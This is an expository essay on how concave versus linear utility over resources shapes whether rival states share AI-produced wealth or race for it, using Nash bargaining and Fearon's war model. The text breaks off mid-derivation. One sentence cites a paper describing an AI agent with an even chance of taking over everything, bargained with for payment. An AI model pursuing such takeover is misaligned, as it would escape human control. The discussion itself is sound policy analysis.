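# Concave versus linear utility over resources in AI race payoffs

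## The choice between a guaranteed share and a gamble on winning

An actor assumed to have linear utility values the millionth unit of a resource as much as the first, while one assumed to have concave utility values each further unit less than the one before. The difference matters in AI races because two rival powers may have to choose between agreeing in advance to divide the wealth that advanced AI produces and competing for all of it. An actor with concave utility will often accept a modest share to avoid the risk of ending up with almost nothing, but one with linear utility will hold out for a share as large as its average winnings from racing.

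### The race and the alternative to it

The race is a contest between states, usually the United States and China, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes racing as putting ever more resources into AI development, and giving safety a lower priority, in order to be first. Being first is attractive because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. The argument for expecting such a lead is that AI systems that can do AI research help to build better systems, which do the research faster still, and the same may happen with chips and the factories that make them.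 If this feedback is quick enough, a small lead could grow into a gap that the rival never closes.

Some writers doubt that superintelligence would give the leader a decisive advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and that others expect espionage to erode any lead. Rendall et al. also doubt that China is racing yet. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume a decisive advantage and conclude that it makes racing more dangerous, because a rival would have reason to attack before the project succeeded, and systems that improve fast enough to provide such an advantage are the hardest to control. States still face the choice between sharing and racing if they believe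 someone could win outright, whether or not they are right.

To share resources, the parties would have to agree on a division before anyone knows who would win the race. The research organisation Forethought describes such an agreement in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The United States and China divide future resources while each still thinks it might lose, and they install automated systems to monitor and enforce the agreement. Each party's guaranteed share is what the agreement promises it regardless of who would have won. Forethought compares the timing to house insurance, which you can't buy after lightning has struck. An earlier paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), considers two nations deciding whether to deploy one powerful AI system jointly or build one each. If they cannot agree on the joint system's policy, both may prefer separate systems,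 and an arms race could follow.

### Utility and the value of a gamble

Utility is a number that represents how much an actor values an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, contemporary decision theorists usually treat it as a measure of preference, so it covers altruistic and ideological aims as well as selfish ones. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Expected-utility theory holds that a rational actor picks the option with the highest expected utility.

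The choice between a guaranteed share and a gamble depends on how much more an actor values one outcome than another, as well as on how it ranks them. Nearly every actor would rank 100 units of resources above 50, and 50 above none, but actors differ over how much better 100 is than 50 compared with how much better 50 is than none. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli gave the example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought it sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket but foolish for a pauper, although the average payout is 10,000 for both, because the first 9,000 ducats are worth more to the pauper than the next 11,000.

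A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that an actor values exactly as much as the gamble. An even chance of 100 units of resources or nothing yields 50 units on average, and for an actor with linear utility the certainty equivalent is also 50. If utility is instead the square root of resources, which is concave, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0, so the gamble's average utility is 5. A guaranteed 25 units has the same utility, so this actor would prefer any guaranteed amount above 25 to the gamble. Under convex utility, each extra unit is worth more than the last, and the certainty equivalent is higher than the average yield. For an actor whose utility is the square of its resources, it is about 71 units.

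Two rivals who each face this gamble have 100 units between them, whoever wins. If both have square-root utility, each values racing as much as a guaranteed 25 units, which is its certainty equivalent. The surplus from a deal is total resources minus the sum of the certainty equivalents, so they have 50 units to bargain over. If both have linear utility, their certainty equivalents add up to 100 and the surplus is zero. They are indifferent between racing and an even split, so they have no reason to negotiate one.

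The square root belongs to a standard family of curves, u(r) = r^(1−γ)/(1−γ), in which gamma (γ) sets how fast extra resources lose value. Gamma is 0 for linear utility and one half for the square root. When gamma is 1, the logarithm replaces the formula, and every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. When gamma is 1 or more, ending up with nothing counts as infinitely bad, so the comparison only makes sense if the loser keeps something. If the winner gets 100 units and the loser keeps 1, the certainty equivalent at even odds is 50.5 units when gamma is 0, about 30 when it is one half, 10 when it is 1, and about 2 when it is 2.

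When gamma is above 1, utility is also bounded, approaching a ceiling as resources grow. At gamma 2, raising the prize from 100 units to a million moves the certainty equivalent only from 1.98 to just under 2. Some philosophers think all rational utility must be bounded, partly because of the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 dollars if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The average payout is infinite, but the expected utility is finite because extra dollars are worth less and less. If the prizes are amounts of utility instead of dollars, the expected utility is infinite too, unless utility is bounded.

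### One curve or two

In expected-utility theory, a single curve represents both how fast additional resources lose value to an actor and how much the actor dislikes risk. Some theorists separate the two. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), also from the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives the example of two people who both prefer one cup of coffee to a coin-flip between none and two, but for different reasons. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of several cups equally but dislikes giving up a guaranteed minimum. As Quiggin recounts in *Expected utility* (2002), the economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that an analysis of risky choice needs a measure of the value of wealth under certainty and a separate account of attitudes to uncertainty. The philosopher Lara Buchak separates them with a risk function, which sets how much weight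 a person gives to good outcomes that are uncertain. An actor who values every unit equally but gives an even chance of winning a weight of one in four would value the 100-unit gamble at 25, just as the square-root actor does. If the loser keeps 16 units, though, the square-root actor's certainty equivalent is 49 and the other's is 37.

A government that turns down a gamble may therefore be close to having all the resources it can use, or it may simply dislike gambling. Suppose that someone, at any level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if a single utility curve explains this refusal, the same person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum whatever. That is absurd, so caution over small stakes is a poor guide to choices over very large ones. Critics of theories that separate attitudes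 to risk from the utility of resources argue that these theories lead people to make plans they will later want to abandon. Forethought's calculations about AI deals use a single curve.

### What decides the choice

Besides the curve, the choice depends on the loser's payoff, the chance of winning, and the chance that the promised share actually arrives. It is easy to change two of these at once and credit the result to the curve. Changing one at a time in the 100-unit gamble alters the share that each actor would need in order not to race:

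| Situation | Linear utility | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 100 or nothing, share certain to arrive | 50 | 25 |
| Loser keeps 16 units | 58 | 49 |
| Chance of winning is 80% | 80 | 64 |
| Share has an 80% chance of arriving, otherwise nothing | 62.5 | 39 |

The loser's payoff is what the losing side still has after the race, from a modest income down to subjugation, and it matters most to the concave actor. A consolation prize of 16 units nearly doubles the share that the square-root actor demands but adds only 8 units to the linear actor's demand, so a concave actor who expects a tolerable defeat may bargain almost as hard as a linear one. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1−W, where W runs from 0 to 1 and measures the size of the winner's advantage. If losing means subjugation, a count of resources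 may not capture what the loser fears. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind a rival.

Each side acts on its own estimate of its chance of winning, and these estimates may differ. AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so rivals can easily disagree about who is ahead. If two actors with square-root utility each believe they have an 80% chance, each wants 64 of the 100 units and no division satisfies both. Because their utility is concave, a division can still satisfy both if they are only somewhat overconfident, with each estimating its chance at up to about 70%.

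Suppose the race also carries a one-in-five risk of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, and the rivals have equal chances of winning otherwise. The linear actor's certainty equivalent falls from 50 to 40, so it too prefers an even split to racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in no actor's interest, citing added risks of this kind and doubts about the decisive advantage. Their argument could succeed even if every state had linear utility.

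The promised share may not arrive, because states have no higher authority to enforce an agreement between them. Forethought observes that a party has a strong reason to break the deal once it is confident that doing so would win it most of the resources, and that sanctions or a damaged reputation would hardly deter an actor about to dominate everyone else. In the 100-unit gamble, if the promise has only an even chance of being kept, both linear and square-root actors would need to be promised all 100 units, which makes the deal the same gamble as the race. If the chance is any lower, no share is large enough to match the race.

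Just above that threshold, how much an actor must be offered depends heavily on the shape of its utility curve. A promise with a 51% chance of holding must still offer the square-root actor about 96 units. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which is about paying AI systems to cooperate rather than about states, describes an agent with a sharply bounded curve and an even chance of taking over everything. That agent would accept about $394 on the same 51% promise.

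### The case for sharing and the case for racing

People who expect sharing to appeal point to the size of the gains. If AI multiplies the available resources many times over, half of them would be far more than either side has today, and the other half would add comparatively little value. Drexler (2024) argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that this prospect of abundance weakens the incentive to fight over shares. Fighting would also put the first half at risk.

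The opposing view is compatible with food, housing and medical care losing value as one gets more of them, because rivals also want other things. People value positional goods, such as rank or power, for having more of them than others do, and a thousandfold increase in everyone's resources would not create more top positions. Some moral aims may also be close to linear in resources, since someone who wants as much good done as possible can use the last star as readily as the first. Jens Jørund Tyssedal, whose forthcoming paper Rendall and colleagues set against Drexler's essay, denies that AI can end scarcity.

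Drexler concedes that great wealth would soften rivalry over status only to a degree, and he calls the value people place on power over others "problematic". He is more hopeful about security, because he believes stable defence is possible even between parties with very unequal resources. If he is wrong about that, a state could want the larger share for its safety long after it had stopped caring about the wealth.

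## Two powers deciding whether to split the gains

Forethought's paper on early agreements models the choice between sharing and racing with a few numbers. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they race, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. If they reach a deal first, they divide 10,000 units between them, for instance 5,000 each. Both know that one side will win outright without a deal, and they agree on the probability p that it will be the United States.

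### Which shares each side would accept

A side should accept a guaranteed share if the utility of that share is at least as high as the expected utility of racing. For the United States and a share of s units, the rule is:

u(s) ≥ p × u(10,000) + (1 − p) × u(1)

China's rule is the same, with p and 1 − p swapped. Forethought assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of the resources they control, so it gives them logarithmic utility. In base 10, 1 unit has a utility of 0, 10 units have a utility of 1, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4. At even odds, racing has an expected utility of 2, which is also the utility of 100 units, so each side's certainty equivalent is 100 units. An even split has a utility of 3.7, which is far better than racing. The two sides together need only 200 of the 10,000 units to match the value of racing, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. Any division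 that gives each side more than 1% of the total is better for both than racing.

The gain comes entirely from removing uncertainty. Forethought illustrates this with two agents who have square-root utility and face a coin-flip that leaves one of them with 100 units and the other with 25. Each has an expected utility of 7.5. If they agree to split the 125 units equally, each has a utility of 7.91, although neither gets more on average. For any concave utility curve, the utility of the average amount is higher than the average utility, a result known as Jensen's inequality. The AI race is a more extreme version of the coin-flip because the winner gets 10,000 times as much as the loser.

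When one side is more likely to win, it needs a larger share. The United States' certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units and China's is 10^(4(1−p)), which gives these figures:

| Chance that the US wins | US needs at least | China needs at least | Surplus from a deal | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 36.9% |
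| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

Both sides can find a deal they prefer to racing unless one of them is certain to win. They both prefer the 5,000–5,000 split to racing if the United States' chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, a deal must favor the likely winner for both to prefer it. If the United States has a 99% chance of winning, it would want at least 91% of the total, and China would accept as little as about 0.01%.

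Two powers with 90–10 odds would not necessarily agree on an even split. The United States would rather have 5,000 units than race, but it knows that China would accept 2.5, so it has good reason to ask for more than half. The 8–92% range covers the odds at which an even split beats racing. Predicting which of the many acceptable splits the two would choose requires a theory of bargaining.

China would accept 2.5 units, even though it has 10 today, because the model assumes that the race will go ahead if there is no deal, and China would then have a 90% chance of ending up with 1 unit. The acceptance rule doesn't include either side's present holdings. If China could keep its 10 units without signing anything, it would never accept less than 10, so the weaker side's position in this model is weak partly because it can't opt out of the race.

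### The same race with linear utility

If both sides have linear utility and even odds of winning, each needs 5,000.5 units from a deal, which is the average of 10,000 and 1. Together they need 10,001 units, but the deal divides only 10,000 because it doesn't include the unit that the loser keeps after a race. If the deal divided 10,001 units, the surplus would be zero, as it was for the linear pair in the 100-unit gamble.

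No division suits two linear actors, whatever their odds of winning, unless racing itself destroys something. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, for example, it needs 9,000.1 units and China needs 1,000.9, which again adds up to 10,001.

Races and wars usually do destroy something, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that this leaves two rational states with settlements they both prefer to war. Many scholars of international relations had supposed otherwise. In Fearon's model, states A and B disagree over how to divide something, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. War costs A c_A and B c_B, measured relative to the value of the whole territory. With linear utility, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, so both prefer peace if A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. This interval, called the bargaining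 range, is as wide as the two sides' costs added together.

In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over $100. Either can start a fight, which would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. Fearon adds that risk aversion tends to widen this range, and that if both sides are risk-averse, a range exists even when fighting costs nothing. A bargain can therefore be possible because it avoids the destruction of a fight or because the parties dislike the gamble, but only the first reason applies to actors with linear utility.

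In an AI race, the destruction might be an accident with a system that nobody can control. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the race destroys everything, and that the two sides have equal chances of winning otherwise. Racing is then worth 0.85 × 5,000.5 units to a linear actor, or about 4,250. The two sides together need about 8,501 units to accept a deal, which leaves a surplus of about 1,499. Each additional percentage point of disaster risk adds roughly 100 units to the surplus.

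This surplus leaves much less room for a deal than logarithmic utility does. At even odds, both sides will accept only if each gets between 42.5% and 57.5% of the total. An even split suits both only if each side's chance of winning, assuming no disaster, is between about 41% and 59%. Inspections and monitoring could also use up the gains. If they took 1,500 units, two linear actors would again have no deal, but two logarithmic actors at even odds could spend most of the prize on monitoring and still prefer the agreement to the race.

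The risk of disaster makes little difference to whether logarithmic actors should share, because their gain from sharing is already close to its maximum without that risk. If the disaster leaves each side with 1 unit, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, a 15% risk lowers each side's certainty equivalent from 100 units to 50, and the surplus from sharing rises from 9,800 to 9,900. Someone trying to persuade two governments to share should therefore find out whether their utility is linear or logarithmic. Evidence about accidents could determine whether linear governments should share, while logarithmic ones would have a strong reason to share even if the technology were perfectly safe.

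### When only one side has concave utility

The two powers may have different attitudes to risk. Suppose the United States has linear utility and China has logarithmic utility, with even odds and no risk of disaster. The United States needs 5,000.5 units to accept a split and China needs 100, which leaves a surplus of 4,899.5. So a deal is possible even if only one power has concave utility.

The deal won't be even, because 5,000 units is half a unit less than the United States could expect from racing. China's share could be anything from 1% to just under 50%. The usual way to predict where two parties would settle in such a range is the solution the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) sets out the four conditions Nash started from. There should be no other agreement that both sides prefer. Two sides in identical positions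 should do equally well. If some options the parties did not choose become unavailable, their choice should stay the same. Changing the units in which we measure utility should make no difference, since those units are arbitrary.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. It takes each side's gain in utility compared with having no agreement, multiplies the two gains together, and selects the agreement for which the product is largest. If China receives s units, its gain is log₁₀(s) − 2. The United States receives 10,000 − s, so its gain is 4,999.5 − s. The rule therefore selects the s that maximises:

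(log₁₀(s) − 2) × (4,999.5 − s)

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives 4,999.5/s − 1 = ln(s/100), where ln is the natural logarithm. The solution is s ≈ 1,379, where both sides are about 2.62. China gets about 14% of the total and the United States gets 86%, even though each was equally likely to win the race.

China does badly for two reasons. First, its alternative to a deal is worse than the United States'. If the two sides divided the surplus units equally, China would get its 100 plus half of 4,899.5, or about 2,550 units, roughly a quarter of the total. Second, China gains less utility from each extra unit as its share grows. At 2,550 units, it already has most of the utility it could hope to get from a deal, so another hundred would add little, but they are worth as much to the United States as any others. Moving units to the American side therefore raises the product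 of the gains until China is down to 1,379.

Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, separate the same two effects in general terms. They prove that, for a particular family of utility curves, one bargainer always benefits when the other becomes more risk-averse, if the agreement is certain. The worse the other side thinks its gamble is, the more there is to divide and the more it will concede to secure an agreement. A linear actor facing a logarithmic one falls just outside this family, but both effects appear in the calculation above.

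### The disadvantage of disliking risk

The mixed pair is an instance of an older result. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under Nash's rule, a bargainer gets less from a more risk-tolerant opponent than from a more risk-averse one. Volij and Winter call this one of the most frequently quoted results in the bargaining literature. The usual explanation is that holding out for better terms risks a breakdown in the talks, and a risk-averse party will concede more to avoid one. Nash's rule doesn't model the talks, but Rasmusen (2020) reaches the same conclusion with a model that includes the risk of breakdown. In that model, each player chooses how tough to be, greater toughness makes a breakdown more likely, and the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share.

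How much this tells us about governments depends on which gambles they want to avoid. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that the result is fragile. They construct bargainers who are more risk-averse than others over almost the whole range of outcomes, except for gambles that could end in breakdown or something comparably bad, and who still get better terms against every opponent. Under Nash's rule, aversion to gambles among good outcomes doesn't affect who gets the better terms. A government is a weak bargainer if the first thousand units already give it most of what it wants, but it need not be weak just because it sees little difference between 6,000 units and 9,000.

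Volij and Winter raise a different objection, replacing expected-utility theory with the economist Menahem Yaari's theory, in which a person values every dollar equally and dislikes risk for its own sake. If the alternative to agreement is a guaranteed amount, two such bargainers divide the money in the same way however risk-averse they are. In an AI race the alternative is a gamble, so a dislike of gambling would still weaken a government's position, but only by lowering the value it places on the race. Suppose that China valued every unit equally and disliked gambling so much that it, too, would accept 100 units to avoid the race. Nash's rule would then give it about 2,550 units. If it had a logarithmic utility curve instead and would still accept 100 units, it would get 1,379. Knowing how little a government would accept to avoid a race is therefore not enough to predict what it would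 get.

The conclusion can reverse if the agreement is itself risky. Li and colleagues find that a bargainer may then lose when the other side becomes more risk-averse, because the agreement is worth less to that side and there is less to divide. A treaty that might collapse is a risky agreement, so a cautious government could need better terms before signing.

In the simple case, though, a government with concave utility has a reason to hide it. If China had logarithmic utility but could convince the United States that it had square-root utility, Nash's rule would give it about 3,720 units instead of 1,379, a gain of 23% of the entire prize. But if the United States came to believe that China's utility was linear, it would conclude that no deal was possible and race.

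Two governments with logarithmic utility could also end up racing. To get better terms, each might insist that it would rather race than accept an even split. If each believed the other, they would race and give up a surplus of 9,800 units. This is close to one of Fearon's explanations for why rational states sometimes fight even when bargains are available. Leaders know things about their own strength and willingness to fight that their rivals don't, and they can get a better deal by misrepresenting what they know. Their rivals understand this, so telling the truth may not help.

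Martin Osborne models bargaining as a war of attrition in which each party waits for the other to give in, and neither is sure what the other is like. He finds that a party may want to appear more risk-averse than it is. In the standard models, however, a party has an incentive to appear less risk-averse, so a government's public indifference to risk is poor evidence of its real preferences.

### What waiting costs

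Forethought argues that governments would shrink the surplus from a deal by waiting until they know more, as they often do with difficult negotiations. In its account, the surplus comes from uncertainty about who will win, and new information gradually removes that uncertainty.

The proof relies on two facts. First, today's estimate of p must equal the estimate the two sides expect, on average, to hold tomorrow (it is a martingale). If they expected the estimate to go up, they would already have raised it. Second, the surplus is a concave function of p, so it loses more when the odds move away from even than it gains when they move the same distance towards even. Its second derivative, −16 × (ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1−p))), is always negative. Jensen's inequality then implies that the expected surplus tomorrow is no higher than the surplus today, and it is lower whenever news might change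 the odds.

If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news is equally likely to give the United States a 90% or a 10% chance, the surplus will fall from 9,800 units to 6,016 either way. When one side is already ahead, news might raise the surplus by making the odds more even, but the surplus still falls on average. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance today and is equally likely to have an 81% or a 99% chance tomorrow. The surplus will be 8,256 units in the first case and 879 in the second, for an average of 4,568, compared with 6,016 today.

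A deal tomorrow would still divide 10,000 units, but waiting exposes both sides to a new gamble over the terms. If they always split the surplus into equal numbers of units, a deal today would give the United States 6,989 units and China 3,011. A deal tomorrow would give the United States 5,866 and China 4,134, or the United States 9,560 and China 440. With logarithmic utility, tomorrow's deal is worth the same to the United States as a guaranteed 7,488 units, so it would rather wait. It is worth only 1,349 units to China, which would much rather sign today.

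These two values add up to about 8,838 units, 1,162 short of the total, so China can offer the United States enough to sign immediately. Both would be better off with 8,000 units for the United States and 2,000 for China than if they waited. This agrees with Forethought's conclusion that the leading side has some reason to hold out, while the trailing side should want to settle early and can offer the leader enough to do the same.

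The argument works only if utility is concave. For two linear actors facing a 15% risk of disaster, the surplus is 1,499 units whatever each side's odds of winning, so they don't mind if those odds change before they sign. They might still want an early deal if the risk of disaster rises as the race goes on, but uncertainty about the winner gives them no reason to hurry.

A government can also lose by signing too early. Forethought considers the objection that people may give up future resources because they don't expect to have much use for them, and later discover moral, ideological or selfish uses. In the mixed example, China accepts 1,379 units because it believes its utility is logarithmic. If it later realised that it valued every unit equally, it would see that it had given up a gamble worth 5,000.5 units on average. Forethought notes that when the Russian government gave its citizens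 vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most of them sold the vouchers almost at once for very little.

One remedy would be to agree only for a limited period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be to them. But Forethought points out that a side that has grown more powerful by the review will get better terms, so a temporary deal gives up much of the insurance that made an early deal attractive. The parties may also race to be stronger when the deal expires. A cap on how much of the future anyone can sign away, perhaps 10%, would limit the damage from a mistake without this drawback, though it would also limit the gains.

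### Disputed odds, enforcement and an uncertain prize

Forethought assumes that both powers agree on the odds. Overconfident rivals may find no division that satisfies both. In Fearon's $100 example, if each party is sure of winning, fighting is worth $80 to each.

Two actors with logarithmic utility can be so overconfident that each believes it has a 92% chance of winning, and both will still prefer 5,000 units to the race. Two actors with linear utility who face a 15% risk of disaster can't both accept an even split if each puts its own chance of winning above about 59%. So the claim that a deal exists depends heavily on the assumption that the two sides agree on the odds, unless both have logarithmic utility.

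The result about delay is more sensitive to it, because the proof requires both sides to expect no change in the odds on average. If each government has a secret project that it believes will put it further ahead, each will expect its rival to become more pessimistic once the project is known, and both may prefer to wait. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so lasting disagreement must come from private information. He also recognises that leaders may believe their own nationalist rhetoric, or that analysts may reach different conclusions about complicated technology. He classes both as failures of full rationality, though neither would be surprising in a contest over AI.

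The calculations also assume that both sides will get what they agreed to. Fearon's second main explanation for war is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain that both would prefer, and a large surplus doesn't remove the temptation to break one.

Another assumption is that the parties can divide what they are competing for. Resources are easy to divide, but a decisive advantage over everyone else is not. Fearon accepts that an indivisible issue could in principle cause a war between rational states. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and no one proposed that the two candidates alternate. But he attributes such failures to divide an issue mostly to other causes, often domestic politics, because states can in principle add money or other issues to the bargain, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska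 from Russia. An AI agreement could work similarly if both powers gave up the chance of dominance and divided the income and territory it would have brought. This would satisfy a government that wanted dominance for those resources, but not one that wanted dominance for its own sake.

Finally, nobody knows how large the prize will be, so two parties with different attitudes to risk can also trade risk. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility. Each will receive 100 units if the total is large and 10 if it is small, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the total is large, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if it is small. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's average falls from 55 to 44, but his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5, so he is better off too.

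A United States with linear utility and a China with logarithmic utility could do the same. Their agreement could promise China a fixed number of units, rather than 14% of an unknown total, and leave the United States the rest. This would protect China if AI produced much less wealth than expected, as long as there was enough to cover the fixed amount. In return, the United States would keep a larger share if AI produced much more than expected.

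## How the size of the prize and the exact utility curve change the answer

In Forethought's example, the winner gets 10,000 units and both governments have logarithmic utility. A different prize or curve can move the share a government needs from half the total to almost nothing. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, has argued since 2018 that a large enough prize would give rivals little reason to be greedy. Whether he is right depends on which concave curve the rivals have.

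### Drexler's case for moderation

Drexler made the argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and again in a 2024 essay of the same name. He starts with two actors dividing a fixed total, so that whatever one gains, the other loses. He then supposes that the total grows, first by 50% and then a thousandfold, and compares an even split with one side taking 90%. He uses diagrams, but the comparison also works in numbers if each side starts with 10 units and has logarithmic utility in base 10:

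| | Total grows by 50%, to 30 units | Total grows a thousandfold, to 20,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the total | 15 units | 10,000 units |
| 90% of the total | 27 units | 18,000 units |
| The 10% left for the rival | 3 units | 2,000 units |
| Utility gained by going from today's 10 units to half | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| Further utility gained by taking 90% instead of half | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With 50% growth, a government gains more utility by raising its share from half to 90% than it gains from the growth under an even split. With thousandfold growth, the larger share adds less than a tenth as much utility as the growth does.

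The amount of growth also changes the rival's position. A rival with 10% of the total has 3 units after 50% growth, down from 10 today, but 2,000 after thousandfold growth. Drexler points out in his talk that larger growth also reverses which of two kinds of greed is harsher. With 50% growth, taking all the new resources is milder than taking 90% of the total, because the rival keeps its original 10 units. With thousandfold growth, taking all the new resources is far harsher, because those 10 units are only 0.05% of the total.

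Drexler adds that greed provokes conflict, and concludes that this risk makes the expected gain from trying to grab everything negative. He gives no figures, but we can calculate some from the table. Suppose a government bids for 90% and, if the bid fails, gets 1 unit, like the loser of the race. With logarithmic utility, it should bid if the risk of failure is below 18% under 50% growth, or below 6% under thousandfold growth. With linear utility, the threshold falls only from 46% to 44%.

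### What growth leaves unchanged

The last row of the table has the same number in both columns because a 90% share is 1.8 times as large as a 50% share, and under logarithmic utility, multiplying resources by 1.8 adds the same utility whether one starts from 15 units or 10,000. The rival's share falls from 50% to 10%, which divides its resources by five and lowers its utility by 0.70, again regardless of the total.

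So growth raises the amount both sides could lose if the dispute goes badly, but it doesn't make a government with logarithmic utility care less about its share. If the thousandfold growth were certain and haggling carried no danger, two such governments would have exactly as much reason to haggle over 20,000 units as over 20.

The argument also depends on the loser missing out on the growth. If a failed bid left the government with 10% of the new total instead of 1 unit, a logarithmic government should bid whenever the risk of failure was below 27%, and this threshold would be the same for 50% growth, thousandfold growth or none. For every curve in the standard family, multiplying all the possible outcomes by the same factor doesn't change the choice between them. A government that expects AI to enrich winners and losers by the same factor therefore has no more reason to be moderate than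 it has today.

Drexler's argument is stronger for disputes over things that don't grow. He predicts that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to people who expected great abundance. If those resources are worth 1 unit, they add 0.041 of utility to a government with logarithmic utility and 10 units, and about 0.00004 to one with 10,000. Growth makes a fixed amount nearly worthless to such a government, but not a fixed percentage of the total, because the amount that percentage represents grows too.

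### How the choice looks from today

In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler acknowledges that the logarithmic curve gives equal weight to equal ratios. He imagines someone with $100,000 a year to spend who compares staying at $100,000 with rising to $200,000, and then compares having $100 million with having $200 million. The logarithmic curve assigns the same value to both differences, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that the value of a difference depends on one's current position. From today's position, he argues, the gap between half of an enormous total and 90% of it looks small.

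The footnote may show only that most people's utility is more sharply curved than the logarithm, which is a simpler explanation of the same preference. Someone whose gamma is 2 values the step from $100,000 to $200,000 a thousand times as much as the step from $100 million to $200 million, however much they already have. Under square-root utility, the step from $100 million is instead worth about 32 times as much as the step from $100,000.

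Whether an agreement lasts depends on which explanation is right. If the value of a share depends on one's present position, a government that has settled for half will want to reopen the deal once it is rich, because a rise from 10,000 units to 18,000 will then look as attractive as a rise from 10 to 18 looks now. If gamma is above 1, the government will remain satisfied with half.

Anyone who rejects Drexler's appeal to the starting position can still accept his point about risk, because it works with an ordinary logarithmic curve. But the claim that a larger share becomes less valuable as the total grows would then require a gamma above 1. For a total of Q units, the utility gained by moving from half to 90% is:

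Q^(1−γ) × (0.9^(1−γ) − 0.5^(1−γ)) / (1−γ)

This gain rises with Q when gamma is below 1, stays the same when gamma is 1 (logarithmic utility), and falls when gamma is above 1. Raising Q from 30 units to 20,000 makes the gain about 26 times larger under square-root utility (gamma of 0.5) and about 667 times smaller when gamma is 2.

The appeal to the starting position also depends on the speed of growth. Drexler stresses that the parties must face one decision covering the whole expansion, since a series of smaller decisions would not have the same effect. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If governments renegotiated at each doubling, an even split would add 0.30 of logarithmic utility each time and taking 90% would add a further 0.26, so taking 90% would look nearly as attractive as it does with 50% growth. At 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the usual rate of global growth,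 a thousandfold increase takes two centuries. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider, as an assumption, a future in which superintelligence raises growth rates by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold rise in the growth rate would bring the thousandfold increase within five years.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler repeats the condition that there must be a single large move. He writes that under logarithmic utility, the marginal utility of a greater share diminishes while the shared interest in achieving the gains grows. He is right about the shared interest. The value of a greater share does diminish as the share itself gets larger, but that is equally true of today's resources.

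### The smallest share each curve accepts

The same dividing line appears in the choice between a guaranteed share and the race. At even odds, with 1 unit for the loser, a government needs at least the following percentage of the prize:

| Utility curve | Prize of 100 units | 10,000 units | 1,000,000 units | Limit for very large prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (gamma 0) | 50.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
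| Square root (gamma 0.5) | 30% | 25.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Gamma 0.75 | 19% | 9% | 7% | 6.25% |
| Logarithmic (gamma 1) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Gamma 2 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 0 |

The curves give such different answers only because the prize is large compared with what the loser keeps. If the winner got 11 units and the loser kept 9, a government with linear utility would want 10 units and one with a gamma of 2 would want 9.9. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1971 that anyone who maximises expected utility is almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are small enough, and *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* extends the point to stakes of $1,000 or more.

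To see where the limits come from, call the prize M, the loser's payoff L, the chance of winning p and the certainty equivalent c. For any gamma other than 1:

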